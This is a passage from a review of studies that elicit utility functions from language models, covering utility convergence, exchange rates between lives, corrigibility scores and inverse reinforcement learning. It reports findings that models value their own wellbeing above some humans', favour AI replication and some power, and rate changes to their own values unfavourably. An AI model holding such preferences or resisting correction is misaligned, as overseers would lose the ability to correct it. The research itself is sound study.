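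The utility of a means changes whenever a system revises its estimate of what the means will lead to. For example, the utility of a clear explanation depends on how likely the system thinks it is to be true rather than invented. Researchers who want a function that stays the same should therefore expect the utilities of final outcomes to be more stable than those of means, and should record which outcomes on their list are which.

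For the last measure, the researchers asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire if they could save only one. They fitted a utility to saving each painting and checked whether the model had named the one with the highest utility. The largest models did so on more than 60% of questions. With many paintings to choose from, that is far better than chance, and it shows that the utilities are not just an artefact of A-or-B questions. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility maximisation, which is a strong name for agreement between two kinds of stated preference, since the models are still answering hypothetical questions.

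These results make a fairly strong case that a single utility function describes the answers of a more capable model better than those of a less capable one. They are weaker evidence about why. Suppose a small model and a large one had identical preferences, but the small one misread a third of the questions and answered those at random. Its answers would be less decisive, contain more cycles, fit its own utility function less well and show larger errors on lotteries. Most of the trends in the table would therefore appear without any difference in values. Mazeika and colleagues prefer the interpretation that value systems emerge with scale. Their finding that a simple probe can predict the utilities from a large model's internal activations, but hardly at all from a small one's, gives this some support. However, a small model that misreads questions might also represent the outcomes badly,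 so the finding does not rule out the simpler explanation.

### Whose utility function it is

The researchers checked whether superficial changes to the prompt affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and capitalisation, added typos, rephrased the question, and relabelled the options from A and B to alternatives such as Red and Blue. They also put the questions after long extracts from software-repair tasks, to see whether the preferences drifted over a long conversation. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. For GPT-4o mini, they tracked the utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes through ten stages of a software task and found almost no drift.

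Assigning the model a persona had a much larger effect. The researchers told a model that it was a particular politician and then elicited its utilities with the same method. The utilities of a simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those of a simulated Donald Trump. The researchers did this to place real models on a political map, but it also shows that one trained network can produce many utility functions, each presumably quite coherent. The function that the method finds by default describes the network playing the character it adopts when nobody assigns it one. If a developer deploys the model with instructions to play a different role, that function may no longer describe the model, even though its capability has not changed.

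### Utility convergence

Mazeika and colleagues also compared different models' utility functions. They listed each model's utilities and calculated the cosine similarity between every two lists, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and around 0 if they are unrelated. Strong models resembled each other much more than weak models did, even when they came from different developers. The researchers call this *utility convergence* and suspect it happens because developers train their models on much of the same text.

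As a second check, they grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU accuracy and measured how much the utilities varied within each group. The variation fell steadily as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.976. The grouping itself strengthens this correlation, because neighbouring groups share most of their members, which makes their averages similar and smooths out irregularities.

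The proposal requires one system to keep its values as it becomes more capable. Convergence suggests that capable systems have a predictable set of values, but it is a comparison between different systems. If several models start with different values and end up with similar ones, most of them must have changed along the way. A utility function fitted to a weak model would describe strong models badly, because the same comparison shows that weak models resemble strong ones less than strong ones resemble each other.

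Noise could also explain the apparent convergence. Suppose all the models have the same true utilities, and each fitted list adds random error to them. If the error has the same variance as the true utilities, two such lists will have a correlation of 0.5 on average. If the error has a ninth of that variance, the correlation will be 0.9. So if weak models' lists contain more error, weak models will seem to disagree and strong models to converge, even though they all have the same values. To find out how much of the convergence is due to noise, researchers could elicit each weak model's utilities twice, using separate sets of questions. If the two lists agree closely with each other but not with the strong models' lists, the weak model does have different preferences.

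Mazeika and colleagues point out that the lists are also not perfectly comparable, because each outcome is a piece of news whose value depends on what the model already believes. A model that believes cancer has already been cured might give that outcome a low utility just because the news adds little. The researchers found little sign of such distortions in practice, but suggest giving every model the same background facts.

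The values the models converge on are partly political. When the researchers elicited the models' utilities for 150 US policy proposals and plotted them alongside those of the simulated politicians, most of the models formed a tight cluster. The researchers connect this with earlier reports that language models lean left.

### Exchange rates

A utility function that covers different quantities of different goods implies a rate at which the system would exchange one for another. To find these rates, Mazeika and colleagues elicited utilities for outcomes involving N units of a good X, such as N lives in a particular country, and fitted a curve to them:

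U_X(N) = a_X·ln(N) + b_X.

The logarithm means that each doubling of the quantity adds the same amount of utility. The curve usually fitted very well, and the researchers dropped any good for which it did not. They calculated the exchange rate between two goods by finding the quantities that had equal utility.

Their best-known result is that GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To see how such a number arises, suppose, with made-up coefficients, that both countries have a slope a of 1, and that b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, since ln(1) is 0. N American lives have the same utility when ln(N) = 2.3, so N is about 10.

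Because the calculation turns differences in utility into ratios, it can make modest differences look enormous. If both slopes were 0.5 instead of 1, the same gap of 2.3 would give 0.5·ln(N) = 2.3, an exchange rate of about 100 to 1. An error of only 0.35 in one of the b's would then double or halve the rate. The order in which a model ranks two countries is therefore more trustworthy than the exchange rate between them. GPT-4o's rate of ten lives for one was also inferred from many answers about different numbers of people, not from a direct offer of that trade.

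Even so, the example shows that elicitation can reveal preferences that direct questions miss. GPT-4o may deny valuing people in one country above people in another if someone asks it outright, but the pattern in its choices suggests that it does. Under the same method, its choices also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some named people. If these preferences also governed its actions, they would be among the clearest reasons to call a utility function unacceptable.

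Some acceptable attitudes do not fit the curve at all. For example, a system that refuses on principle to trade lives has no exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that utilities can express such rules only awkwardly, with infinite values. If the system is forced to pick a letter anyway, the calculation will still produce an exchange rate.

### Time, power and changes to a model's own values

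A utility function also has to specify how much a system cares about the future. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and another sum after a delay of between one month and five years, and worked out how large the delayed sum had to be for a model to value the two equally. Two standard ways to describe the results are exponential discounting, in which each month of delay reduces value by the same percentage, and hyperbolic discounting, in which the value after n months is divided by 1 + kn, where k is a constant, so that it falls quickly at first and slowly later. Hyperbolic curves fitted the more capable models better, and GPT-4o's answers followed one closely. The researchers left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

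The paper stresses that hyperbolic discounting, which is also typical of people, gives more weight to the distant future than exponential discounting does. It also complicates the search for a constant utility function, because an agent's ranking of two payments can reverse as time passes, even if the agent has not become more capable or learned anything. Suppose an agent with k = 0.1 can have $1,000 in 40 months or $1,500 in 50 months. Today it values the first at 1,000/5 = $200 and the second at 1,500/6 = $250, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. After 40 months, the $1,000 is worth its full value and the $1,500, still ten months away, is worth $750, so the agent takes the $1,000. The experiment only included choices between money now and money later, so it does not show whether language models reverse in this way. But researchers who compare two versions of a system should keep the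 delays in their questions the same for both.

The results on power are more encouraging. The researchers scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI and checked whether models preferred the high-scoring ones. More capable models were increasingly averse to *coercive* power, which depends on physical force, though a few capable models still favoured it. All the models moderately preferred non-coercive power, and this preference hardly changed with capability. They also tended to prefer outcomes in which AI systems similar to themselves replicate. According to the paper's main text, this tendency grows with scale, but its correlation with MMLU is only 0.20, which is weak evidence of a trend.

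The finding most relevant to the proposal is about how models rate changes to their own values. The researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped. For example, if a model gives a fall in poverty a utility of 2 and a kayak a utility of 0, coming to prefer the kayak would be a reversal of size 2. They elicited utilities for many such futures and calculated the correlation between the size of the reversal and the utility the model gave that future, which they call a corrigibility score. The score fell as capability rose (correlation −0.64), so more capable models tended to rate large changes to their values less favorably.

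This could mean capable models will resist correction, but the measure doesn't isolate such resistance. Someone with excellent values would also dislike the idea of coming to prefer a kayak to a fall in poverty, and could still be happy for others to correct their mistakes. The descriptions of the futures also leave out who makes the change and why. A model that answers at random would score about 0, so the downward trend may again partly reflect more capable models answering less randomly. Mazeika and colleagues say the results do not show present-day models actively resisting changes.

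If the trend is real, it creates a trade-off. A system that wants to keep its current values is more likely to have the same utility function at the next capability level, and so to pass a test of stability, but it is also harder to correct if that function turns out to be unacceptable. A stable function is therefore reassuring only if people have examined its content before the system can protect it.

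### Rewriting utilities to match a simulated citizen assembly

If elicitation reveals unacceptable preferences, developers could try to replace them, which Mazeika and colleagues call *utility control*. Mazeika and colleagues chose as their target the preferences of a citizen assembly, a group of people selected by lot to consider a public question. They simulated the assembly by having a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, play the citizens.

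For each question, the model played six citizens. Their age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and home state came from US census data, and the researchers made each a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability. Each citizen voted for one of two outcomes without consulting the others. The share of votes for option A became the target probability of answering A, so four votes out of six gave p = 2/3.

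The researchers used these targets to train a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, the training minimised

−p·ln P(A) − (1 − p)·ln P(B),

where P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities of answering A and B. This quantity is lowest when P(A) equals p, so the model learns how divided the citizens were as well as which side won. A second term penalised changes in the model's internal activations on ordinary text, to keep its other abilities intact.

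The data consisted of 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes. The researchers used 10,196 questions for training and kept 2,550 for testing. The model agreed with the majority of the simulated citizens on 73.2% of the test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. It also moved away from the cluster of other models on the political map. Its free-form answers matched its top-ranked option on 30.0% of questions, down from 36.6% before training.

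Mazeika and colleagues regard this as evidence of significant generalisation. The test questions were new, but they paired outcomes from the same list of 373, and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. A model that had only learned where the citizens ranked each outcome would do well on new pairs. A stricter test would leave some outcomes out of the training and check whether the model ranked them as the citizens do. The political map may come closer to this, but the researchers describe the shift there as visible and give no figure for it.

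The NeurIPS version presents the experiment as a proof of concept and warns against substituting simulated citizens for real ones. Within those limits, the experiment shows that a brief round of training can change a model's stated preferences considerably without making the model more capable. Only the free-form results test whether anything beyond the A-or-B answers changed, and at 30.0% they leave open what the retrained model would do if it had to act. The experiment does not show that the new preferences survive more training, so a developer who rewrites a system's utilities and then trains it further would have to elicit them again.

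## How elicited utilities fare in harder tests

Mazeika and colleagues mostly tested their fitted utilities on new questions of the same kind, about outcomes from the same list. Anyone who uses a utility function to judge a system also needs it to hold when an outcome on the list changes a little, and to predict what the model does as well as what it answers. Later studies tested both, with mixed results.

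### Making an outcome gradually better

If a model would rather see global poverty fall by 10% than receive a kayak, it should also choose a 20% fall over the kayak. Ajayi and colleagues based their comparison of graded outcomes, described earlier, on this idea. The seven versions of each outcome form a ladder from worse to better, with the original in the middle. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the other six versions, GPT-5.5 checked their order, and the researchers kept the 100 of 146 ladders that passed all their checks.

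One ladder and one of the 30 comparison outcomes give a curve of seven win rates, each based on 20 answers, ten in each order. A model passes if the curve is *strictly monotone*, meaning that the win rate never falls from one step to the next. For example, this curve passes:

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90

The curve would fail if the fifth number were 0.48, because the model would then have chosen the fifth version slightly less often than the fourth. Each model's score is the share of its 3,000 curves that pass.

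Scores averaged 59.5% and ranged from 10.1% for the pretrained-only version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. GPT-5.4 Mini beat both Nano and the full-size model, with and without reasoning. With reasoning, Mini scored 74.3% and the full-size model scored 58.6%, barely ahead of Nano. Reasoning helped Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super by a few points but did not help GLM-4.5.

When choosing between two versions from the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99.0% of the time, yet it passed only 41.3% of the curves. It often chose an improved version less frequently than the original when each was compared with the same third outcome.

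Despite these failures, the position of a step on its ladder was a good guide to the models' choices. For each ladder, Ajayi and colleagues fitted the formula

log-odds of choosing the ladder version = a + b·(step − 4) + c,

where c depends on the comparison outcome. They fitted it to 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Given one answer that chose the ladder version and one that did not, the formula assigned the higher probability to the right one 91.8% of the time. When they shuffled the step numbers, the figure fell to 66.4%. Even the pretrained GLM-4.5, which failed nine curves in ten, reached 79.4%.

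The two results can be reconciled, because an average score of 59.5% is compatible with getting most individual steps right. Each curve has six steps and fails if it dips at any of them. If each step rose or stayed level 92% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.92⁶, or about 61%, of the curves would pass. Real steps are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

A dip also doesn't always contradict the kind of utility function that Mazeika and colleagues fit. In their Thurstonian model, each outcome has its own variance. Suppose the comparison outcome, the kayak, has mean 0 and variance 0.5, and the fourth step has mean 1 and variance 0.5. The AI chooses the fourth step over the kayak with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If the fifth step has a higher mean of 1.2 but a variance of 1.5, perhaps because its wording is vaguer, the probability falls to Φ(1.2/√2), or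 80%, even though the fifth step has the higher utility. A dip that crosses 50% is more serious, because the AI then usually chooses the fourth step over the kayak but the kayak over the fifth step. If it also usually chooses the fifth step over the fourth, its preferences form a cycle.

Strict monotonicity can also be too easy to satisfy. A model that chose the kayak every time, whatever the step, would have a flat curve and pass. The curves for Opus 4.6 were notably flat. With reasoning on, only 58.0% of them showed a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Part of its high score may therefore come from choices that did not change with the improvements. This is not necessarily a fault, because one outcome can be so much better than another that no modest improvement would close the gap. But it does not show that the model can make fine distinctions.

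Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures are more than general noise, because they cluster by subject. Without reasoning, models passed on average 68% of the curves about life and species and 38% of those about personal freedom. With reasoning, they passed 89% and 39%. The researchers suggest that the models have inherited real disagreements about freedom and religion from their training text. This is plausible, but only four ladders were about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so a few awkwardly worded steps could produce the same pattern.

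The proposal handles small distinctions poorly. A fitted function may reliably rank "tampering with a rating" below honest work and still give poor predictions about milder tampering, such as rounding a score up by one point. Researchers who care about a dangerous outcome should therefore list several degrees of it.

### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as people often do. They first fitted utilities to the choices that seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, made between outcomes. The outcomes were policies, or numbers of lives saved among people of a given religion or nationality or among animals of a given species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of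 model and type of outcome.

The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each task had two versions of the prompt that differed only in this outcome. One version used an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

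The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Entries written after a plain request for effort won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. A request for effort also made incident reports 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome made them less than two words longer.

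Zhou and Ackerman rule out several mundane explanations. Offering the preferred outcome worked no better when the gap in utility was larger, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives worked no better than a prompt with no prize. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The models were not already at their limit, because asking for effort clearly beat its baseline prompt, while offering the preferred outcomes did not (48.6%).

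It is harder to tell whether the models lack values or merely did not respond to the incentive. Suppose a model values its preferred outcome at 3 and the other outcome at 1, relative to getting nothing, and extra effort would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The extra effort is then worth 0.3 when the preferred outcome is at stake and 0.1 when the other is. A model that maximises utility will work harder for the preferred outcome only if the disutility of the effort falls between those two amounts. If effort has no disutility, the model should do its best in both cases. But the request for effort helped, which should not have happened if the models were already doing their best.

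Disbelief is a more plausible explanation, since a model that treats the sponsor as fictional expects to gain nothing from either prize. Training could also have taught models to write as well as the prompt seems to require, regardless of what they stand to gain, and a user who asks for effort states directly what they want. In either case, a model could have stable preferences that don't affect its writing.

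After Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals, the entries models wrote when winning would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries for a competition with no prize. So what a prize funds can affect the quality of models' entries. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, rather than taking them from the models' fitted rankings. These causes would presumably come near the bottom of those rankings. If so, very low utilities may affect effort even if ordinary differences in utility do not. Safety training could also produce the effect without any general link between utility and effort.

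Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the same link in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, but effects on task performance were mixed or absent. By contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist in a task that earns a donation depends on who receives the money. Persistence over many steps may be more sensitive to preferences than the quality of a single text is. But if a model gives up early only when the money goes to a harmful cause, it would be repeating the effect of the harmful prizes.

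Zhou and Ackerman conclude that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. Their conclusion is a sound warning against inferring a motive from every fitted utility, but preferences can affect more than effort. The system in the tampering example could choose to tamper when given the option, even if its preferences had no effect on how well it writes essays. Slama and colleagues' findings on advice and refusals suggest that preferences carry over better to such choices. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment also left out the strongest models of 2026 because of their cost.

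### Choosing work and then doing it

Wang and colleagues call their results revealed preferences because a model has to begin the task it picks. In one experiment, they offered models two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when both kinds of task had the same expected output length, so the models were not just avoiding long answers.

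Other preferences came from choices between questions. Wang and colleagues report their strength in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A question scored 310 points lower if its honest answer would be unwelcome to the asker, other things being equal. At that disadvantage, a model that would otherwise choose the question half the time would choose it only about 14% of the time. The models might well describe themselves more favorably if asked whether they avoid uncomfortable truths, but the study did not make that comparison.

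The researchers compared forced choices with free behaviour. When the models could write about anything they liked, 84% of their essays were contemplative in tone. The researchers then had a language model write questions that might have prompted such essays. Nearly every model preferred answering these "leisure" questions to answering ones people had really asked, often by hundreds of Elo points. Agreement between free writing and forced choice is better evidence of a stable disposition than either alone. However, some of the leisure questions' appeal may lie in their style, since a language model wrote them. The researchers tried to prevent this by asking it to use the casual, uneven wording of real questions.

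Coherence rose with capability here too. More capable models had fewer cycles on the questions, and their preferences were stronger both on the questions (correlation 0.51 with the capability index) and on a set of occupational tasks (0.55). These trends extend Mazeika and colleagues' finding to newer models and to choices that the models act on.

Part of the trend in cycles comes from models' tendency to favour an option because it comes first or second. Wang and colleagues put the two options in random order and counted cycles in the raw choices. If a model always picked the first option and saw each pair once, its choices would be effectively random, and about a quarter of its triples would be cyclic whatever it preferred. The bias was large in some models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, where it amounted to odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first option on the occupational tasks. Models that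 reasoned before answering usually showed much less of this bias.

When the researchers left out the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation between capability and cycles on the questions weakened from −0.67 to −0.60, and the corresponding rank correlation (−0.43) was no longer statistically significant. For occupational tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance among 13 models. The researchers still prefer the full results because they consider preferences that change with the order of the options incoherent, whatever the cause. That fairly describes what a user would see. But if weak models just pick the first option more often, fewer cycles in strong models show that they have less position bias, not that their values are more unified.

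Tedium aversion also grew with capability. Its correlation with the index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason, and 0.58 (not statistically significant) among the nine that never do. A utility function fitted to a weak model's choices would therefore tend to underestimate how strongly a more capable model avoids tedious work. Models' preferences can become more consistent as capability increases, even while the content of those preferences changes.

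It is unclear how much it matters to a model that it has to do the task it chooses. A person who chooses the longer task has to spend an afternoon on it, but a model only has to produce more text, which may or may not be a burden for it. For the occupational tasks, the researchers cut the output off after 300 tokens (a few paragraphs), though the models had no way to know this when they chose.

### What models report and how they decide

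*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares what models say about their priorities with the priorities their decisions imply. Four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, read descriptions of patients and chose whether to diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer the decision. A utility function for this problem needs only three numbers: the penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral.

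Decisions alone cannot reveal these costs, because a model may defer either because it fears a missed illness or because it thinks illness is likely. The researchers therefore asked separately for the probability p that the patient had the condition. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4 and deferral 0.5, the expected costs are

diagnose: 1 − p, rule out: 4p, defer: 0.5.

A model with these costs should rule the condition out when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. If it instead reports that a missed illness costs 20, it should rule the condition out only when p is below 2.5%. For a patient with a 10% chance of illness, the model should rule the condition out under the first set of costs and defer under the second.

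The models did overstate how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues calculated how many decisions matched the best choice under the costs each model reported, and under the costs they had inferred from its decisions:

| Model | Reported costs | Inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
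| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

The inferred costs have a built-in advantage over the reported ones because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. Three numbers leave little room for overfitting, but some models deferred almost every time in some settings, and a rule that always defers would match those decisions without revealing much about the models' priorities. For Llama, the inferred costs did only slightly better than the costs it reported when asked about a particular patient, which matched 60.4% of its decisions.

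The inferred costs also depended on the prompt. Yamin and colleagues added the model's own probability estimate to the description of the patient, without adding any medical information. GPT-5 with high reasoning then made decisions that all matched a single set of costs, but deferring had a higher relative cost than it did without the estimate. So a utility function can fit every decision a model makes in one prompt format and still not fit its decisions about the same cases in another.

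These are still decisions about written cases, with no real patients, so the gap is between two kinds of answer, descriptions of priorities and decisions that depend on them. Mazeika and colleagues' method falls between the two because it infers utilities from choices, but the choices are between whole outcomes rather than actions with uncertain results.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) more directly tested the kind of output that method produces. The researchers fitted preferences to models' elicitation answers and used them, without adjustment, to predict the same models' choices in games involving money, a partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. They compared predictions with choices only in the last round, because a selfish-looking move in an earlier round might be an investment in later cooperation. The predictions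 still did not match the choices. The mismatch was most consistent for the model's own payoff, while for the partner's payoff and the environment it varied with the game and the model. Since there is nothing left to plan for in the last round, a failure to look ahead cannot explain the gap, though the models may have understood the games differently from the elicitation questions.

### Changing how the question is put

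Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined whether surveys reveal stable cultural values in language models. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Then they changed the format but not the meaning of the questions, by reversing the order of the answer options or having the model reply with an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift in answers was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries.

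They also found that a model's closeness to a culture on some questions poorly predicted its closeness on others. This matters for any elicited utility function, because researchers can't ask about every outcome and have to assume that the ones they ask about represent the rest.

Khan and colleagues then repeated Mazeika and colleagues' experiment but let a model answer that it was indifferent between two outcomes. They report that the high-level findings did not replicate. This could happen because a model that only slightly favours one country's lives may show that preference when forced to choose, but answer "indifferent" every time when it can.

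Mazeika and colleagues' checks with reworded and reordered questions answer part of the criticism, but every check still required the model to choose one of the two outcomes. Adding a neutral option introduces a different bias, because developers train models not to rank people by nationality, and a model might pick "indifferent" because it is the safe answer. Thornley's test, which adds a small bonus to one option, could help detect this. A model that is really indifferent between saving ten people in one country and ten in another should choose eleven in either country over ten in the other. If it still favours one country when that means saving fewer people, its claim of indifference is false.

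Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar mixture of stability and fragility in a simpler setting, where twelve models chose between investments described only by their expected return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently, almost always rejected an investment that was worse in both respects, and responded smoothly to gradual changes. All were averse to risk, though to different degrees. But moving an option to another place on the menu could change the value a model attached to it. Adding a third investment that nobody should want could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The models' rankings mostly stayed the same, so moving or adding options affected their choices only when two options were nearly tied.

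Buchanan and Foster could see this because they looked at the scores from which a model's answers come. Before each word, a language model assigns a score to every possible next word, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much randomness enters the choice between them. If the answers A and B have scores u(A) and u(B), then at temperature τ

P(A) / P(B) = e^((u(A) − u(B))/τ).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores divided by the temperature. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the model chooses A 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the model almost always gives the higher-scoring answer, however small the gap. Researchers who infer utilities from sampled answers should therefore use the same temperature for every model they compare, because the utilities they measure depend partly on that choice.

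The order of a model's preferences thus seems more stable than their strength. The order is enough for an evaluator who needs to know only that a system ranks tampering below honest work. An evaluator who wants to work out the odds of success at which the system would switch to tampering also needs the distances between utilities, which changed with the set of options offered, even when the options were plain numbers.

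### Why the studies disagree about scale

Mazeika et al. and Wang et al. found that coherence rises with capability, but Ajayi et al. found that it does not. The disagreement can't be due only to the studies testing different models, because some models appear in more than one study. Of the 20 models Wang et al. tested, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest capability score and GPT-5.4 tied for the highest. On the ladders, Llama scored 60.0% and GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 58.6%.

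Some measures pose harder choices than others. Cycles among a kayak, a fall in poverty and an asteroid impact are easy to avoid, because the utilities are so far apart that a model would have to misread a question badly to get the order wrong. Neighbouring steps of a ladder have similar utilities, so a small effect of wording can reverse them. A model could therefore become much more consistent about large differences without improving on small ones. Buchanan and Foster's finding that instability appears near indifference supports this, although the models they tested handled gradual changes well when two numbers described each option.

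Temperature probably adds to the disagreement. Ajayi and colleagues set it to 0, so ten repetitions of one question will usually give the same answer. A win rate then tends to be 0, 0.5 or 1, and a tiny change in the underlying scores can move it by 0.5. When Wang and colleagues measured the strength of preferences, they used a temperature of 1 and fitted a smooth model to the choices, so the same tiny change would barely show in their results.

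The comparison also depends on how weak the weakest models are. Mazeika and colleagues included models so weak that they often answered erratically, which left much more room for improvement than there is among recent models. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, the fitted utilities predicted between 93.4% and 95.6% of held-out choices for all seven models, including 93.6% for the smallest, which has 9 billion parameters. The outcomes in that study were narrower than those in Mazeika and colleagues' list and perhaps easier to rank. Still, held-out accuracy of this kind can no longer separate recent models by much, even if the coherence of their values changes.

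"Scale" also means different things in these studies. Ajayi and colleagues base their claim mainly on three sizes of GPT-5.4, and distillation may have helped the smaller ones. The other two groups compare models from many developers by their scores on ability tests. Higher-scoring models may also have been trained more to give consistent answers, which is not always true of larger models. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) treat coherence as improving with both scale and explicit training, and cite the benefit of reasoning on the ladders as support.

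The evidence that coherence rises with capability is therefore strongest for choices between clearly different outcomes and for comparisons of weak models with moderately strong ones. Among strong models, and for fine distinctions, reasoning and training seem to matter at least as much as size. Anyone extending a utility function from today's systems to more capable ones is working with strong models, and none of these studies shows that greater capability alone will make the function fit those models better.

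## Inferring a reward function from behaviour, and what behaviour leaves undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain a step-by-step record of what an agent did. Unlike elicitation, which uses answers to questions that researchers have written, IRL can use behaviour in long tasks with real consequences. But it needs an assumption about how the agent turns reward into behaviour, and if that assumption is wrong, researchers can mistake the agent's errors for its values.

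### The inverse problem

The standard model of an agent acting over time is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a probability T(s′|s, a) that this action leads to state s′, and a discount factor γ. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ times its size, so an agent with a low γ is short-sighted. An agent's *policy* gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

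Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·V(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. An optimal agent always takes an action with the highest Q.

Reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the reverse problem of finding the reward from optimal behaviour. One intended use was to discover what a natural system is optimising, which is close to the proposal's question about an AI. They described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set is usually large because optimality only requires each chosen action to be at least as good as the alternatives.

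### Fitting a reward by maximum entropy

Real agents make mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for them by giving every path through the environment a probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

P(path) = e^(θ·f(path)) / Z.

Here f(path) counts the features of the path, such as miles of motorway or left turns, θ holds the reward for each feature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to whole paths. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that match the average features of the observed paths, so it adds no preference among paths beyond what the match requires.

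Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes that differ only in crossing zero, one or two patches of mud. In ten trips it takes the clean route seven times, the route with one patch twice, and the route with two patches once. That is an average of 0.4 patches per trip. The only unknown is θ, the reward for crossing a patch, and the fitting goes as follows:

1. Start with θ = 0. Each route then has probability 1/3, and the expected number of patches is 1.
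2. Subtract the expected number from the observed one, which gives 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and add the result to θ.
3. Work out the probabilities again. At θ = −0.6 they are 54%, 30% and 16%, and the expected number of patches is 0.62.
4. Repeat. The next correction is −0.22, which brings θ to −0.82 and the expected number to 0.51.

The loop converges to θ ≈ −1.06, where the expected number is 0.4. The fitted probabilities are then 68%, 24% and 8%, close to the observed 70%, 20% and 10%.

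Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a map with more than 300,000 road segments. The map had too many routes to list, so their algorithm computes the expected feature counts by working backwards from the destination and then forwards from the start. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. But the model can imitate drivers this way without recovering their true reward, because once the feature counts match, it does as well as the drivers under any weighting of those features, including their true one.

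The inferred reward also depends on whether the model puts noise in the choice of a whole path or in the choice of each action. If three routes are equally good and two share their first step, the path model gives each a probability of 1/3. An alternative model applies the exponential formula to single actions and scores each action by its best continuation, so it gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. If an agent takes each route a third of the time, someone using this action model will conclude that the two routes with a shared start are better by ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the agent has no preference.

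### Many rewards for one behaviour

If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so a reward of zero explains any behaviour by an optimal agent. This explanation fails for the delivery robot because its choices are noisy, and with zero reward it would take each route equally often. Zero reward can't be ruled out this way for an agent that never errs. If the robot had always taken the clean route, the loop would have lowered θ forever. We could infer from the record that the robot avoids mud, but not how strongly. Since more capable agents may make fewer mistakes, their behaviour may reveal less about the strength of their preferences.

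Another ambiguity remains even when mistakes are plentiful. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can change a reward in the following way without changing the best policy. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and let

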